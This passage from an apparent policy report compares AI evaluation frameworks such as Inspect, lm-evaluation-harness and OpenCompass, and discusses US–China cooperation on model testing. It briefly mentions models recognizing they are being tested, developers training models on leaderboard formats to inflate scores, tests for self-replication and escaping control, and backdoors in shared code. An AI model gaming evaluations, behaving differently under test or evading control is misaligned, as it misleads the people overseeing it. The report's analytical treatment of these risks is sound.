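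Each epoch starts again from the original files. Attempts are a separate setting. An agent with three attempts whose first answer is wrong learns that it was wrong and can submit again within the same run, keeping its earlier work.

### Limits on messages, tokens and time

Inspect can stop an agent when it reaches a set limit on messages, model turns, tokens, time or cost. Inspect still scores the sample, though UK AISI's *Setting Limits* says the result is nearly always "incorrect". But an agent that had repaired mean.py and then ran out of messages before submitting would still pass, because check_mean() tests the file. A scorer that reads the submitted answer would probably fail it.

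Whether a limit counts turns or messages can matter as much as its size. A turn is one call to the model, but it usually adds several messages, because the model's reply and each tool result count separately. If the conversation starts with two messages, an agent that calls one tool per turn gets 14 turns under a 30-message limit, while an agent that calls three gets 7.

Token limits vary even more, depending on which tokens are counted. By default, Inspect counts all tokens, including the earlier conversation that the model receives again at every turn, but an evaluator can choose to count only the tokens the model writes. Ignoring instructions and tool results, a model that writes 1,000 tokens per turn will have written 31,000 tokens after 31 turns and received 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 30) = 465,000, for a total of 496,000. A limit of 500,000 on all tokens would stop it at about this point,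 while the same limit on written tokens would allow 500 turns.

Inspect also has two kinds of time limit. One counts all elapsed time, and the other, the "working limit", leaves out delays such as waiting for an overloaded model service.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on two software engineering benchmarks by about 25 per cent. About 8 per cent of the institute's shorter hacking tasks were solved only by agents with at least 10 million tokens. Models needed at least 30 million to complete one longer simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

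Extra tokens do not help on every benchmark. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AISI suggests that larger budgets help most where agents can check their own work, such as by running code. Newer models also gained more than older ones, so a test with a small budget can understate the gap between them.

### The log and its viewer

Inspect writes a log for every task it runs and, unlike lm-evaluation-harness, includes the prompts and replies by default. UK AISI's *Log Files* lists the fields, and the main ones for the mean.py task might contain the following:

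| Field | Contents | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| version | Version of the log format | 2 |
| status | Whether the run started, finished or failed | "success" |
| eval | The task, the model and the time of the run | fix_mean, the model's name, the date |
| plan | The solver and the model's settings | react() with its two tools |
| results | Overall scores | 0.6 |
| stats | Tokens that the model received and wrote | Totals for all five runs |
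| error | Details of a technical failure | Empty |
| samples | The input, output, target and score of each run, with its messages | Five entries |
| reductions | Each sample's combined score over repeated runs | 0.6 |

The status "success" means the software finished its work. It would appear even if the agent had failed to repair the file in all five runs.

The log viewer opens in a web browser and shows the messages and scoring decisions for each run. For the two failures on mean.py, a reader could see whether the agent misunderstood the fault, edited the wrong file or found that a tool did not work. If a tool did not work, the score would understate the model's ability, which is one reason UK AISI increasingly studies transcripts as well as pass rates.

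Logs of long runs can reach several gigabytes, too much for anyone to read in full. Inspect Scout, a companion program, searches them for problems such as refusals, faulty sandboxes and signs that the model recognized the test. Tools from other organisations, such as Docent from the research group Transluce, can also import the logs.

Evaluators can correct a score after the run. Inspect keeps the original value and has fields for who made the change and why. It can also turn a log into a settings file for repeating the run. The file includes the task's name, the model, the solver and the limits. Anyone else repeating the run also needs the task's code and data, the same sandbox environment and access to the same model.

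### Who maintains Inspect and its benchmarks

UK AISI now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, whose founder JJ Allaire created the framework while working at the institute. The code had over 50 contributors in November 2024. By June 2026 it had more than 240, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*.

A separate collection, Inspect Evals, contains ready-made tasks. In *Announcing Inspect Evals* (2024), Allaire wrote that organisations had been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left the code without outside review. UK AISI started the collection with two non-profits, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, and it has grown from dozens of evaluations to more than 200. They include several agent benchmarks that used to take a long time to set up and that an evaluator can now start with one command. Some still need up to 32 gigabytes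 of memory.

Generality Labs, a non-profit in London, maintains the collection. Its *Inspect Evals* (2026) says that the organisation accepts code only from people it has approved in advance. Others can report faults and upload logs that demonstrate them. They can also add their own evaluations to a public register, which links to code they keep elsewhere. A Chinese laboratory could therefore list a benchmark without handing over its code, but it would need approval to change the shared version of an existing one.

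### Running many agents at once

One laptop can run mean.py five times, but a benchmark with hundreds of samples, each with its own sandbox, needs more machines. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists add-ons for this purpose. UK AISI makes one for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many computers, and others for virtual machines. Meridian Labs connects Inspect to the commercial cloud services Daytona and Modal, and METR offers Hawk, a platform for running whole evaluations in the cloud.

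In June 2026 UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the equipment and working methods that surround its evaluations, with links to the code where the code is public. It has five layers:

| Layer | What it covers | What it would provide for mean.py |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | The framework for testing models | The task, agent loop, scorer and log |
| Isolate | Containment that matches the risk | The container without a network |
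| Connect | The link to companies' models, with records of use and control of costs | Access to the model, and a record of what the five runs cost |
| Run | The researcher's machine, data and computing power | Somewhere to write and start the test |
| Scale | Supercomputers for hosting the largest open-weight models, whose files anyone can download | Nothing, unless the tested model is one of these |

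UK AISI says organisations can adopt single components or use all five layers as a model for building their own institute. Inspect covers most of the first layer, so two organisations that use it may still differ greatly in the computing power and security behind their tests.

### What Inspect fixes and what evaluators choose

Inspect gives every test the same structure and every log the same format, but leaves most of the test's content to the evaluator.

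| Part | What Inspect fixes | What the evaluator chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The fields of a sample | The instructions and files |
| Scaffold | How it connects to the rest of the task | The loop, the prompts and the number of attempts |
| Tools | How the model requests them and receives results | Which tools the agent has |
| Sandbox | A separate one for each sample, with commands sent from outside | Its type, software and network access |
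| Limits | What each limit counts | Which limits apply and how high they are |
| Scorer | How it receives the agent's work and returns a score | The marking rule, the judge and the way of combining repeated runs |
| Log | Its fields and file format | Whether anyone else may see it |

An American evaluator could give an agent 30 messages and no internet access for the mean.py task, while a Chinese evaluator could allow 300 messages and web search. Both could truthfully say they had run the same sample in Inspect. Differences in these settings or in the scaffold can change scores. When several governments tested agents together in 2025, UK AISI recalled a finding from earlier joint exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

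Inspect also changes quickly. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists 11 releases between 6 and 31 October. One added support for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Another corrected two scorers that had given full marks whenever the software's text cleanup left the target empty. A third changed the order in which some tests send text and images to the model, and the maintainers warned that repeating those tests might give different results. As with lm-evaluation-harness, evaluators who compare scores therefore need to know which version produced each one.

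## Three views on what shared frameworks achieve

All three frameworks leave many choices to the evaluator, so it is not obvious what rivals gain by running the same one. Some people expect shared open tools to make testing methods more alike without a treaty. Others reply that evaluators who run the same program can still differ in their prompts, settings, test content and institutions. Still others object on security grounds that a rival could tamper with shared testing code or learn from it how to build stronger AI. Several people who argue for one of these views accept part of another.

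### Common tools can bring methods together without a treaty

The UK government published Inspect in May 2024, saying this would allow "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world". Ian Hogarth was more cautious. He said successful collaboration on testing means having a "shared, accessible approach", and hoped Inspect could be "a building block" for safety institutes, research organisations and universities.

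Neither statement explains how a common tool would make methods consistent, but default settings are one likely way. If laboratories in Shanghai and California run the same version of a task in lm-evaluation-harness and keep the defaults, they follow nearly the same procedure even if they have never been in contact. When the maintainers fix a faulty prompt, both laboratories get the fix when they next update. They can also report their procedure briefly, because naming the task and framework version has become a de facto standard, according to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*.

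None of this requires negotiation, which matters because Trump and Xi's September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to rival states. Its 22 authors, who work at universities and research institutes in Britain, North America and France, argue that standardizing evaluation software, perhaps by publishing the code, can help countries reach a shared understanding of what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. It can also help each country interpret the others' evaluations and build on them. For example, an American who knows Inspect would know where to find the agent's tools and the scores in an Inspect log from a Chinese laboratory.

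They also cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation. Both countries benefited from a lower risk of accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Similarly, the owner of an evaluation framework can publish it and keep the sensitive tests private. But unlike a permissive action link, which works once installed, a framework can't test anything until someone supplies a task.

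Bucknall and colleagues say only that common software can aid understanding. The British government comes closest to the strong claim that common tools are enough by themselves when it writes about a consistent approach, but it says only that Inspect would make such an approach possible.

### Proposals to exchange methods directly

Several specialists want the two countries to exchange testing methods through meetings between experts, whether or not they share software. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, propose regular contact between technical experts in the two governments to discuss testing protocols, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and other ways of assessing a model before release. The discussions would at first cover only cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and failures such as defective code that could damage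 critical infrastructure.

MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the exchange to aim for a treaty "or even shared norms", so the exchange could succeed even if neither side changed its methods. They would also keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda, which would limit how far the two sides could compare results. Most leading Chinese models are open, so American evaluators can run them, but Chinese evaluators cannot run an American model that is available only to approved US users.

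This plan draws on the idea of "AI safety in parallel" from *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026). Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects each country to reduce risks for its own reasons. In Sheehan's view, one of the most valuable things they could share is how to test for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering pathogens or escaping human control. But Sheehan considers agreeing to do the same things "far less important" than both countries getting better at building AI safely, so convergence would be at most a by-product.

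Sheehan also values talks because a detailed conversation often reveals whether officials who claim to take a risk seriously, and who may be bluffing, have thought about the problem. Published task files could provide similar evidence, because an expert can see how carefully someone wrote them. They would not show whether a developer runs the test before releasing a model.

On the Chinese side, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, is more hopeful about common methods. Xiao sees room for "convergence on evaluation methodologies" and on what testing to expect before a model's release, and proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly. Xiao adds that researchers would need places to compare methods, online or in third countries, without fearing that taking part would make later travel harder. This goes further than the Brookings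 proposal, but it would still have to meet Cai Cuihong's demand for strict reciprocity, reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Unofficial cooperation between researchers has outlasted several political crises. In the prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), Yaqi Li attributes this partly to funding from private foundations, which does not depend on government support. Li describes developing evaluation benchmarks as an inherently collaborative task, but the essay's most concrete example is a glossary from Brookings and Tsinghua University that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The glossary is evidence that the two sides can agree on how to explain their terms, which is easier than agreeing on a test.

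### A shared program is not a shared method

*Lessons from the Trenches* describes lm-evaluation-harness as "non-opinionated" about what to evaluate. Its developers designed it to run any benchmark on any model, and do not claim that it makes everyone test the same things. They contrast it with libraries, including OpenCompass, that they say prescribe particular benchmarks.

The developers have opinions about how to run each test, but they say the details are easily lost. They compare the life of a benchmark to a game of telephone. Researchers publish a test, other teams rewrite it for their own models, and each team makes small decisions that it may not report. Those decisions can change both the scores and the ranking of the models. The developers quote one team that said even a supposedly simple test of social bias required "many tricky judgment calls".

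Companies also have reasons to make different choices. The developers observe that evaluations serve as advertisements, so companies feel pressure to pick tasks and prompts that make their models look good. A framework with adjustable settings lets them do this.

Fixing the settings, however, lets developers train their models to match them. Some developers trained their models on the answer format of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that used lm-evaluation-harness, and even on the separator characters in particular versions of the software. Such training can raise a score without improving the ability the test is supposed to measure. American and Chinese companies would have the same incentive if they competed for prestige on one common procedure.

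A shared procedure can also be a poor one, in which case evaluators will agree with each other and still be wrong. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4 per cent on the easier part of ARC with cloze prompts, but only 26.5 per cent, about the level of guessing, with lettered options. The developers note that if everyone had used lettered options from the start, researchers might have wrongly blamed the model's training data for the low score.

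In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) focus on the records of past tests. They found that frameworks give different scores for tests with the same name and save results in "mutually incompatible" formats. They offer a "translation layer" rather than another framework. It is a common schema, or agreed list of fields, into which evaluators can convert results from different frameworks. When two evaluators report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, their database keeps both. Evaluators can keep using different methods as long as they record what they did.

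Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good because everyone needs it but nobody has enough incentive to build it alone. This is a problem for the view that shared tools will spread without official help, since somebody has to pay to maintain them.

The two papers are not fully independent, because Stella Biderman of EleutherAI is an author of both. Anka Reuel of Stanford University is an author of *Every Eval Ever* and the paper by Bucknall and colleagues. Those last two papers do not contradict each other, because common software can make another country's test easier to read even if the scores are not comparable.

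### Different institutions behind the same score

A framework produces a score, but someone has to decide what score counts as dangerous and what to do about it. Asia Society argues that neither government is well organized for this, because of an "expertise-authority gap". The bodies that know most about testing models often lack political or regulatory power, and those with power lack the specialized skills. Xiao uses the same phrase about both countries. In the United States, CAISI has expertise but cannot stop a release. In China, the Cyberspace Administration requires security assessments from developers of large language models, but no body has clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. CnAISDA does not test models itself, although several of its members do.

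The two sides may also want different things from testing, and using Inspect in both countries would not resolve that. Asia Society warns that they could talk past each other if one thinks of AI safety mainly as cyber defence while the other emphasizes access to the systems being tested. Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires such access, an argument that people in Washington can easily interpret as pressure to hand over sensitive technology.

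These institutional differences would obstruct joint decisions more than they would the use of common methods. Shanghai AI Laboratory does not need regulatory power to rerun an American test, but a bilateral agreement on dangerous capabilities would need officials who can commit their governments. Asia Society treats bureaucracy as only one problem and says mistrust and strategic competition remain fundamental obstacles.

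None of these critics calls shared software useless. The developers of lm-evaluation-harness expect common infrastructure to reduce duplicated work and increase confidence in scores, and Batzner and colleagues provide converters for existing frameworks.

### Rivals should not build on common testing code

Tampering is the more familiar security worry. In a letter to the US National Cyber Director, Senator Cotton (2025) argued that open-source communities assume their contributors are benevolent and that state-sponsored developers have begun to exploit this. His main example is XZ Utils, a widely used open-source tool. A contributor known as "Jia Tan" spent years earning trust before planting a backdoor, a hidden way into systems that run the software. Cotton adds that Chinese law can compel companies to give the state technical assistance.

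Cotton's letter is about the software behind US government and defence systems. In it, he asks the government to track contributions from developers in adversary countries, not to ban them. The letter does not mention evaluation frameworks, but its argument applies to them because a framework runs on the evaluator's own machines and handles both the questions and the results.

Some Chinese organizations also distrust American AI. Xiao reports that Alibaba banned internal use of Anthropic's Claude after China's national vulnerability database listed it as having a backdoor vulnerability. Claude is not testing software, but a company that distrusts an American AI product may also distrust American testing software.

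The other worry is that good tests help a rival develop better AI. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, considered what American and Chinese experts could discuss in unofficial dialogues without leaking sensitive information. Testers often use special prompts or extra training to bring out a dangerous ability, and the same techniques could help someone who wants a model with that ability. A reliable test is useful to a rival even without these techniques, because a country can plan the use of its offensive capabilities more easily if it can measure them.

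Guest and Williams separate offensive capabilities, such as knowing how to build biological weapons, from evasive ones, such as a model's ability to copy itself to a server outside its developer's control. They favour sharing technical details of tests for evasive capabilities, because a rival could not easily turn an uncontrollable model against another country. They accept that some risk remains, since METR's tests of whether models can replicate on their own might help people design better agents. Advice that is relevant only to someone who already has a very capable model could also reveal secrets.

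Sheehan likewise sees a "fine line" between learning to test for an ability and learning to build it, and suggests comparing how much a technique improves safety with how much it improves capability. A technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth sharing even with adversaries. These figures are illustrative, and real techniques rarely come with such clear estimates. If technical exchanges seem too risky, Sheehan proposes that the two sides discuss their broader approaches instead.

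Cotton wants monitoring, and Guest, Williams and Sheehan want selective exchange. None of them argues that rivals should avoid all common testing code.

### Four risks in four areas of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues weigh the security worries more systematically. They identify four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety:

- The work could advance AI capabilities worldwide, including harmful ones.
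- It could help the rival's capabilities more than one's own.
- It could expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, such as weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
- It could give a partner the chance to cause harm, for example by planting a backdoor or misusing shared resources.

They then rate these risks in four areas. Verification means checking claims about an AI system or its resources, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure covers computing power, software and other systems that support safety research. Evaluations are methods of testing models.

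| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Allows harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

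Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification are "less-challenging" areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols receive the best ratings because they mostly put existing knowledge in writing and involve no direct contact with AI systems. Verification can often be limited to facts both sides already know. Infrastructure has the highest risk ratings overall, but Bucknall and colleagues add that countries need not avoid cooperation in the harder areas.

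The ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements, and are supported by arguments and examples. They also leave out the benefits of cooperation, so an area with moderate risks could still be the best choice if cooperation there achieved much more than elsewhere.

### Whether Inspect is an exception

Bucknall and colleagues view evaluation frameworks more favourably than other infrastructure. They think high-level frameworks such as Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot likely do not expose sensitive information. Sharing future evaluation methods might give an adversary a clear target for improvement or reveal how to get the best performance from a model, but cooperating on evaluation infrastructure would likely avoid both risks.

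This exception is reasonable because the infrastructure category is so broad. Its moderate ratings come partly from the risks that partners might have to reveal details of their national facilities in order to build on them, and that one partner might use shared computing power to develop harmful systems. A framework such as Inspect does not pose these risks because downloading it gives no access to facilities or computing power.

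Bucknall and colleagues warn that a collaborator could insert backdoors into shared infrastructure, and they do not exempt Inspect. Backdoors are also possible in verification work, but they rate the risk of harmful action there as minimal to moderate because open-source development and rewards for finding bugs can help expose them. Inspect is already open source, so by the same reasoning they might have given it the same lower rating, which would bring its overall risk close to that of verification. The exception therefore fits the ranking if Inspect is unusually safe for a risky category. How safe it is depends on how well public inspection works, and the backdoor in XZ Utils showed that open-source software can still be compromised.

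The exception also covers only the framework, not the tests run in it. If American and Chinese evaluators exchanged task files about hacking or biological weapons, they would be cooperating on evaluations, which carries a moderate risk of exposing sensitive information. Such files can also contain techniques for getting better answers from models. Bucknall and colleagues cite telling a model to "think step by step", which improved performance on many tasks and was later built into the instructions of some reasoning models.

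In tests for dangerous capabilities, the part that rivals can share most safely does the least to align their methods. Safe sharing and common methods conflict less on subjects such as false or biased content, where a test need not reveal specialist secrets. Bucknall and colleagues also see particular value in cooperating on tests in many languages, which require knowledge that no single country has.

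### Four questions of fact

The disagreement depends partly on values, such as how much risk a government should accept for the sake of safer AI abroad. But it also depends on four questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. **Which tools and tests do evaluators in the two countries use?** Common tools can bring methods together only if both sides use them to run the same tests.
2. **Does the same test give the same score in different frameworks?** If it does, evaluators can compare results without sharing software. If it does not, a benchmark's name is not enough to make two scores comparable.
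3. **What is missing before one side can read and rerun the other's tests?** Engineers can write a file converter, but they cannot supply secret questions or access to a restricted model.
4. **Can rivals depend on each other's testing software?** If evaluators can reliably detect tampering, the security objection applies mainly to the content of tests. If they cannot, each side has a reason to keep its own code, even at the cost of results that are harder to compare.

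## Which tools and tests evaluators in the United States and China use

Evaluators in both countries use Inspect, a British framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory used it for agent tests in July 2025, although the lab maintains its own framework, OpenCompass. CAISI uses Inspect to test Chinese models. Both organizations also use several of the same benchmarks, nearly all written in North America. They differ much more in the limits they set for agents, and the two governments want to learn different things from testing.

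### Shanghai AI Laboratory runs both OpenCompass and Inspect

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models from American, Chinese and French developers. The laboratory used OpenCompass to measure their coding, reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. It kept OpenCompass's default settings and took scores from the project's public leaderboard where available.

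The Shanghai laboratory tested agents with Inspect, which it considered well suited to tests that need tools, files and many steps. One of these tests was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require AI assistants to browse the web, read files or run code. The laboratory used Inspect's ready-made ReAct agent, allowed 75 messages, and counted a question as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in five runs. It matched its set-up to a public one from Princeton University. Both the software and the questions came from outside the laboratory, and researchers at Meta and Hugging Face had led the writing of GAIA.

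The laboratory also ran CyBench in Inspect. This benchmark has 40 tasks from four hacking competitions, and in each one the agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The laboratory published its settings:

- Each agent had one run per task and could submit up to three answers in that run.
- The limit was 30 messages.
- The agent worked in Kali Linux, an operating system with hacking tools already installed, and had unrestricted internet access.
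- The prompt gave only essential information. For one task, an easier prompt would have revealed that a list of permitted inputs was the weak point. The laboratory used the harder prompt, which named only a file and a network address.

These details are almost enough for an American evaluator to repeat the test, but the message limit is ambiguous. The laboratory gives the setting as 30 messages, describes it in the text as 30 turns, and labels a chart with 15 rounds. Thirty messages equal 15 rounds if each round adds one reply from the model and one result from a tool. An evaluator who took "30 turns" literally would give the agent about twice as many rounds. The agent's internet access could also affect the results, because players often publish solutions after a competition and the agent might find them.

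*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the February 2026 update of the report, keeps CyBench and expands the laboratory's own PACEbench to 32 simulated environments. PACEbench tests whether an agent can carry out a whole cyberattack. One reason for the update was a finding by the American organization METR that the length of tasks agents can complete half the time has been doubling about every seven months.

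### CAISI's choice of tools

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran its agent tests with the same ready-made ReAct agent that Shanghai had used. It took one science benchmark, OpenAI's FrontierScience, directly from the collection of tasks that already work in Inspect. It also rebuilt ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark, inside Inspect and adjusted the agent to resemble the official version. ExploitBench gives an agent 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome and measures how powerful an attack it can build from each. CAISI used ExploitBench again in July 2026 for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

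The American and Chinese evaluators set very different limits. CAISI limits an agent to 1 million "weighted tokens" on its own hacking benchmark, CTF-Archive. CAISI counts output tokens in full, unique input tokens at 23 per cent, and all input tokens, including repeats, at 2 per cent.

In the earlier example, a model that writes 1,000 tokens per turn reaches 496,000 tokens after 31 turns by Inspect's default count. Only 30,000 of its 465,000 input tokens are unique, so CAISI's formula gives 31,000 + 0.23 × 30,000 + 0.02 × 465,000 = 47,200 weighted tokens. At this rate the model would reach CAISI's limit after about 260 turns, compared with about 15 under Shanghai's limit for CyBench. The benchmarks are different and real turns vary in length, but two evaluators using the same framework and scaffold can test models at quite different levels of effort.

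They also access the models differently. CAISI downloads Chinese models and runs them on its own cloud servers, and warns that the developers' online services might give different results, especially in tests of safeguards. Shanghai ran most open models itself in 2025 but used online services for DeepSeek's. It could test closed American models only through the companies' ordinary online interfaces. CAISI measured the capabilities of such models on versions with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Chinese evaluators can't get those versions, though they can install Inspect in minutes.

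A testing method can pass between the two countries without any agreement, as one prompt format did. For its mathematics tests on GLM-5.2, the US government's CAISI used a format that the Chinese company Z.ai recommends. The format asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. Its wording matches the standard prompt of Humanity's Last Exam, the American benchmark from which Z.ai had adopted it.

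### Other evaluators and the developers

Inspect is also common among private American testers. METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect. In its June progress report, METR (2026) announced the open-source release of Hawk, its cloud platform, for use by others "including at least one government unit". Epoch AI uses Inspect for the tests it runs itself.

American developers vary more in the tools they use. Meta published instructions for reproducing its Llama 3.1 scores in lm-evaluation-harness, and Google DeepMind has released some of its tests for dangerous capabilities as Inspect tasks. Most large companies use internal software to produce the scores they announce, so a public framework is useful mainly for checking those scores.

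Chinese developers do much the same, and some use American open-source work. Moonshot's Kimi K2 report of July 2025 says the company tested the base model with an internal framework derived from lm-evaluation-harness. DeepSeek used an internal framework for V3 in December 2024 but took its prompts for several benchmarks from simple-evals, a small open-source library from OpenAI. Z.ai published its own testing toolkit with GLM-4.5. Alibaba's Qwen3 report of 2025 lists many benchmarks without naming a general framework.

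China has other shared frameworks. EvalScope, from Alibaba's ModelScope community, can run its own tests or use OpenCompass instead. FlagEval, BAAI's evaluation platform, tests models for language, images and other media. Both give Chinese developers an alternative to foreign software and include many of the same international benchmarks.

In the table, "not stated" means that the document in the last column names no general framework.

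| Evaluator | Framework | Main benchmarks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2025 | Not stated | Cybench, CVE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified, MMLU-Pro, GPQA | CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking |
| CAISI, 2026 | Inspect for agent tests and at least one science test | CTF-Archive, ExploitBench, PortBench, SWE-bench Verified, GPQA Diamond, FrontierScience | CAISI on GLM-5.2 |
| METR | Inspect, with Hawk for large runs | HCAST and RE-Bench, its own agent tasks | METR for Hawk; METR's task papers |
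| Epoch AI | Inspect | GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath, mock AIME papers | Epoch AI's benchmarking pages |
| Meta | lm-evaluation-harness for public reproduction | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval | Llama 3.1 instructions |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | OpenCompass for general tests; Inspect for agents and CyBench | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, LiveCodeBench, GAIA, CyBench | Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 report |
| Concordia AI | Not identified | WMDP, CyBench, LAB-Bench, StrongReject, MASK | Its risk monitoring platform |
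| DeepSeek | Internal, with some prompts from simple-evals | MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 report |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Not stated | GPQA Diamond, IFEval, LiveCodeBench, AIME | Qwen3 report |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Internal, derived from lm-evaluation-harness for the base model | MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified | Kimi K2 report |
| Z.ai (GLM) | Its own published toolkit | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench Verified, Humanity's Last Exam | GLM-4.5 report |

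The table understates the number of tools in use, since most organisations test with more than one and describe only some of them. It still shows that no framework is exclusively American or Chinese in practice.

### Where the shared tests were written

The benchmarks overlap even more than the software. The *OpenCompass* team chose six of the many datasets the framework supports for its own table of results, none of them from China: IFEval, Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench.

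Concordia AI relies on foreign tests to monitor risks from frontier models. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in 2025, follows models from 15 leading developers worldwide and covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of human control. Concordia combines tests of what a model can do, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, with tests of whether it refuses harmful requests. It also tests models for honesty because a dishonest model might misreport its abilities or intentions.

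| Benchmark | What it tests | Who led the work | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | New York University | CAISI, Epoch AI, Shanghai, OpenCompass team |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in 14 fields | University of Waterloo, Canada | CAISI in 2025, Shanghai, OpenCompass team |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions in many fields | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | CAISI in earlier tests, OpenCompass team |
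| IFEval | Following exact instructions | Google | Shanghai, OpenCompass team |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming problems | University of California, Berkeley | Shanghai, OpenCompass team |
| AIME | School competition mathematics | Mathematical Association of America | Shanghai (2024 paper), OpenCompass team (2025 paper) |
| CyBench | Hacking competitions | Stanford University | CAISI in 2025, Shanghai, Concordia |
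| WMDP | Knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Concordia |
| LAB-Bench | Practical biology research | FutureHouse, San Francisco | Concordia |
| StrongReject | Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that try to get past safeguards | University of California, Berkeley | Concordia |
| MASK | Honesty under pressure | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Concordia |

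Some tests come from China. Concordia also uses SciKnowEval, from Zhejiang University, to check whether models refuse dangerous questions about biology. UK AISI lists AutoCodeBench, a programming benchmark from the Chinese company Tencent, among the tests that run in Inspect. Shanghai uses SecBench and OpsEval, two Chinese-led benchmarks with questions in Chinese and English, to test knowledge of computer security. Neither benchmark appears in CAISI's recent evaluations.

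Evaluators in the two countries have converged in a limited way. Chinese evaluators have adopted tests that American researchers published, often within months and without needing a government to ask them. American evaluators have adopted far fewer Chinese tests. Shared test items may therefore reflect the influence of American research more than a jointly developed method.

GPQA Diamond has nevertheless become a useful common benchmark. Before relying on its own results, CAISI checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score for V4 Pro. It did the same for GLM-5.2, with an additional check on AIME 2026. A mismatch would have suggested a mistake in how CAISI was running the model. These checks are direct evidence that CAISI's results agree with the developers', though only on tests with short answers that software can mark easily.

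The results agree less well on CyBench. Shanghai reported a success rate of 25 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-0528, while CAISI later reported 35.5 per cent for the same model. The gap is about four of the 40 tasks. Different limits on the agent, different prompts or chance may explain part of it.

Tests with similar names can also contain different questions. CAISI's "OTIS-AIME 2025" uses a mock version of the AIME competition, so its problems differ from those in the real AIME 2025 in OpenCompass's table. CAISI's version of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can repair real software, has 489 problems, while OpenAI's original has 500.

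### Newer tests have less in common

Public benchmarks become less useful over time as models reach scores near the maximum or questions leak into training data. Evaluators then have to replace them, and so far the replacements have been more specific to one country than the originals were.

In December 2025 CAISI's published results for Kimi K2 Thinking included Cybench, the benchmark that both Shanghai and Concordia use. By July 2026 CAISI was describing Cybench, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam as "historical" benchmarks. CAISI still uses their old scores in long-term comparisons, but its main hacking tests are now ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, which has 285 problems from an Arizona State University platform. Shanghai instead added difficulty by expanding PACEbench. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents another new set of tests for frontier risks, led by the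 Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

CTF-Archive and ExploitBench are public, so Chinese evaluators could adopt them as they adopted CyBench. Until they do, the two countries' evaluations overlap most on older tests, which are the least useful for measuring the newest models.

### Two ways to combine the scores

Even identical scores would not give the two evaluators the same headline figure, because they combine benchmarks differently. In its 2025 report, Shanghai rescaled each benchmark so that the worst model it tested got 0 and the best got 1:

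rescaled score = (model's score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

It then averaged the results. When studying a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, it gave half the weight to general benchmarks and half to benchmarks on that subject.

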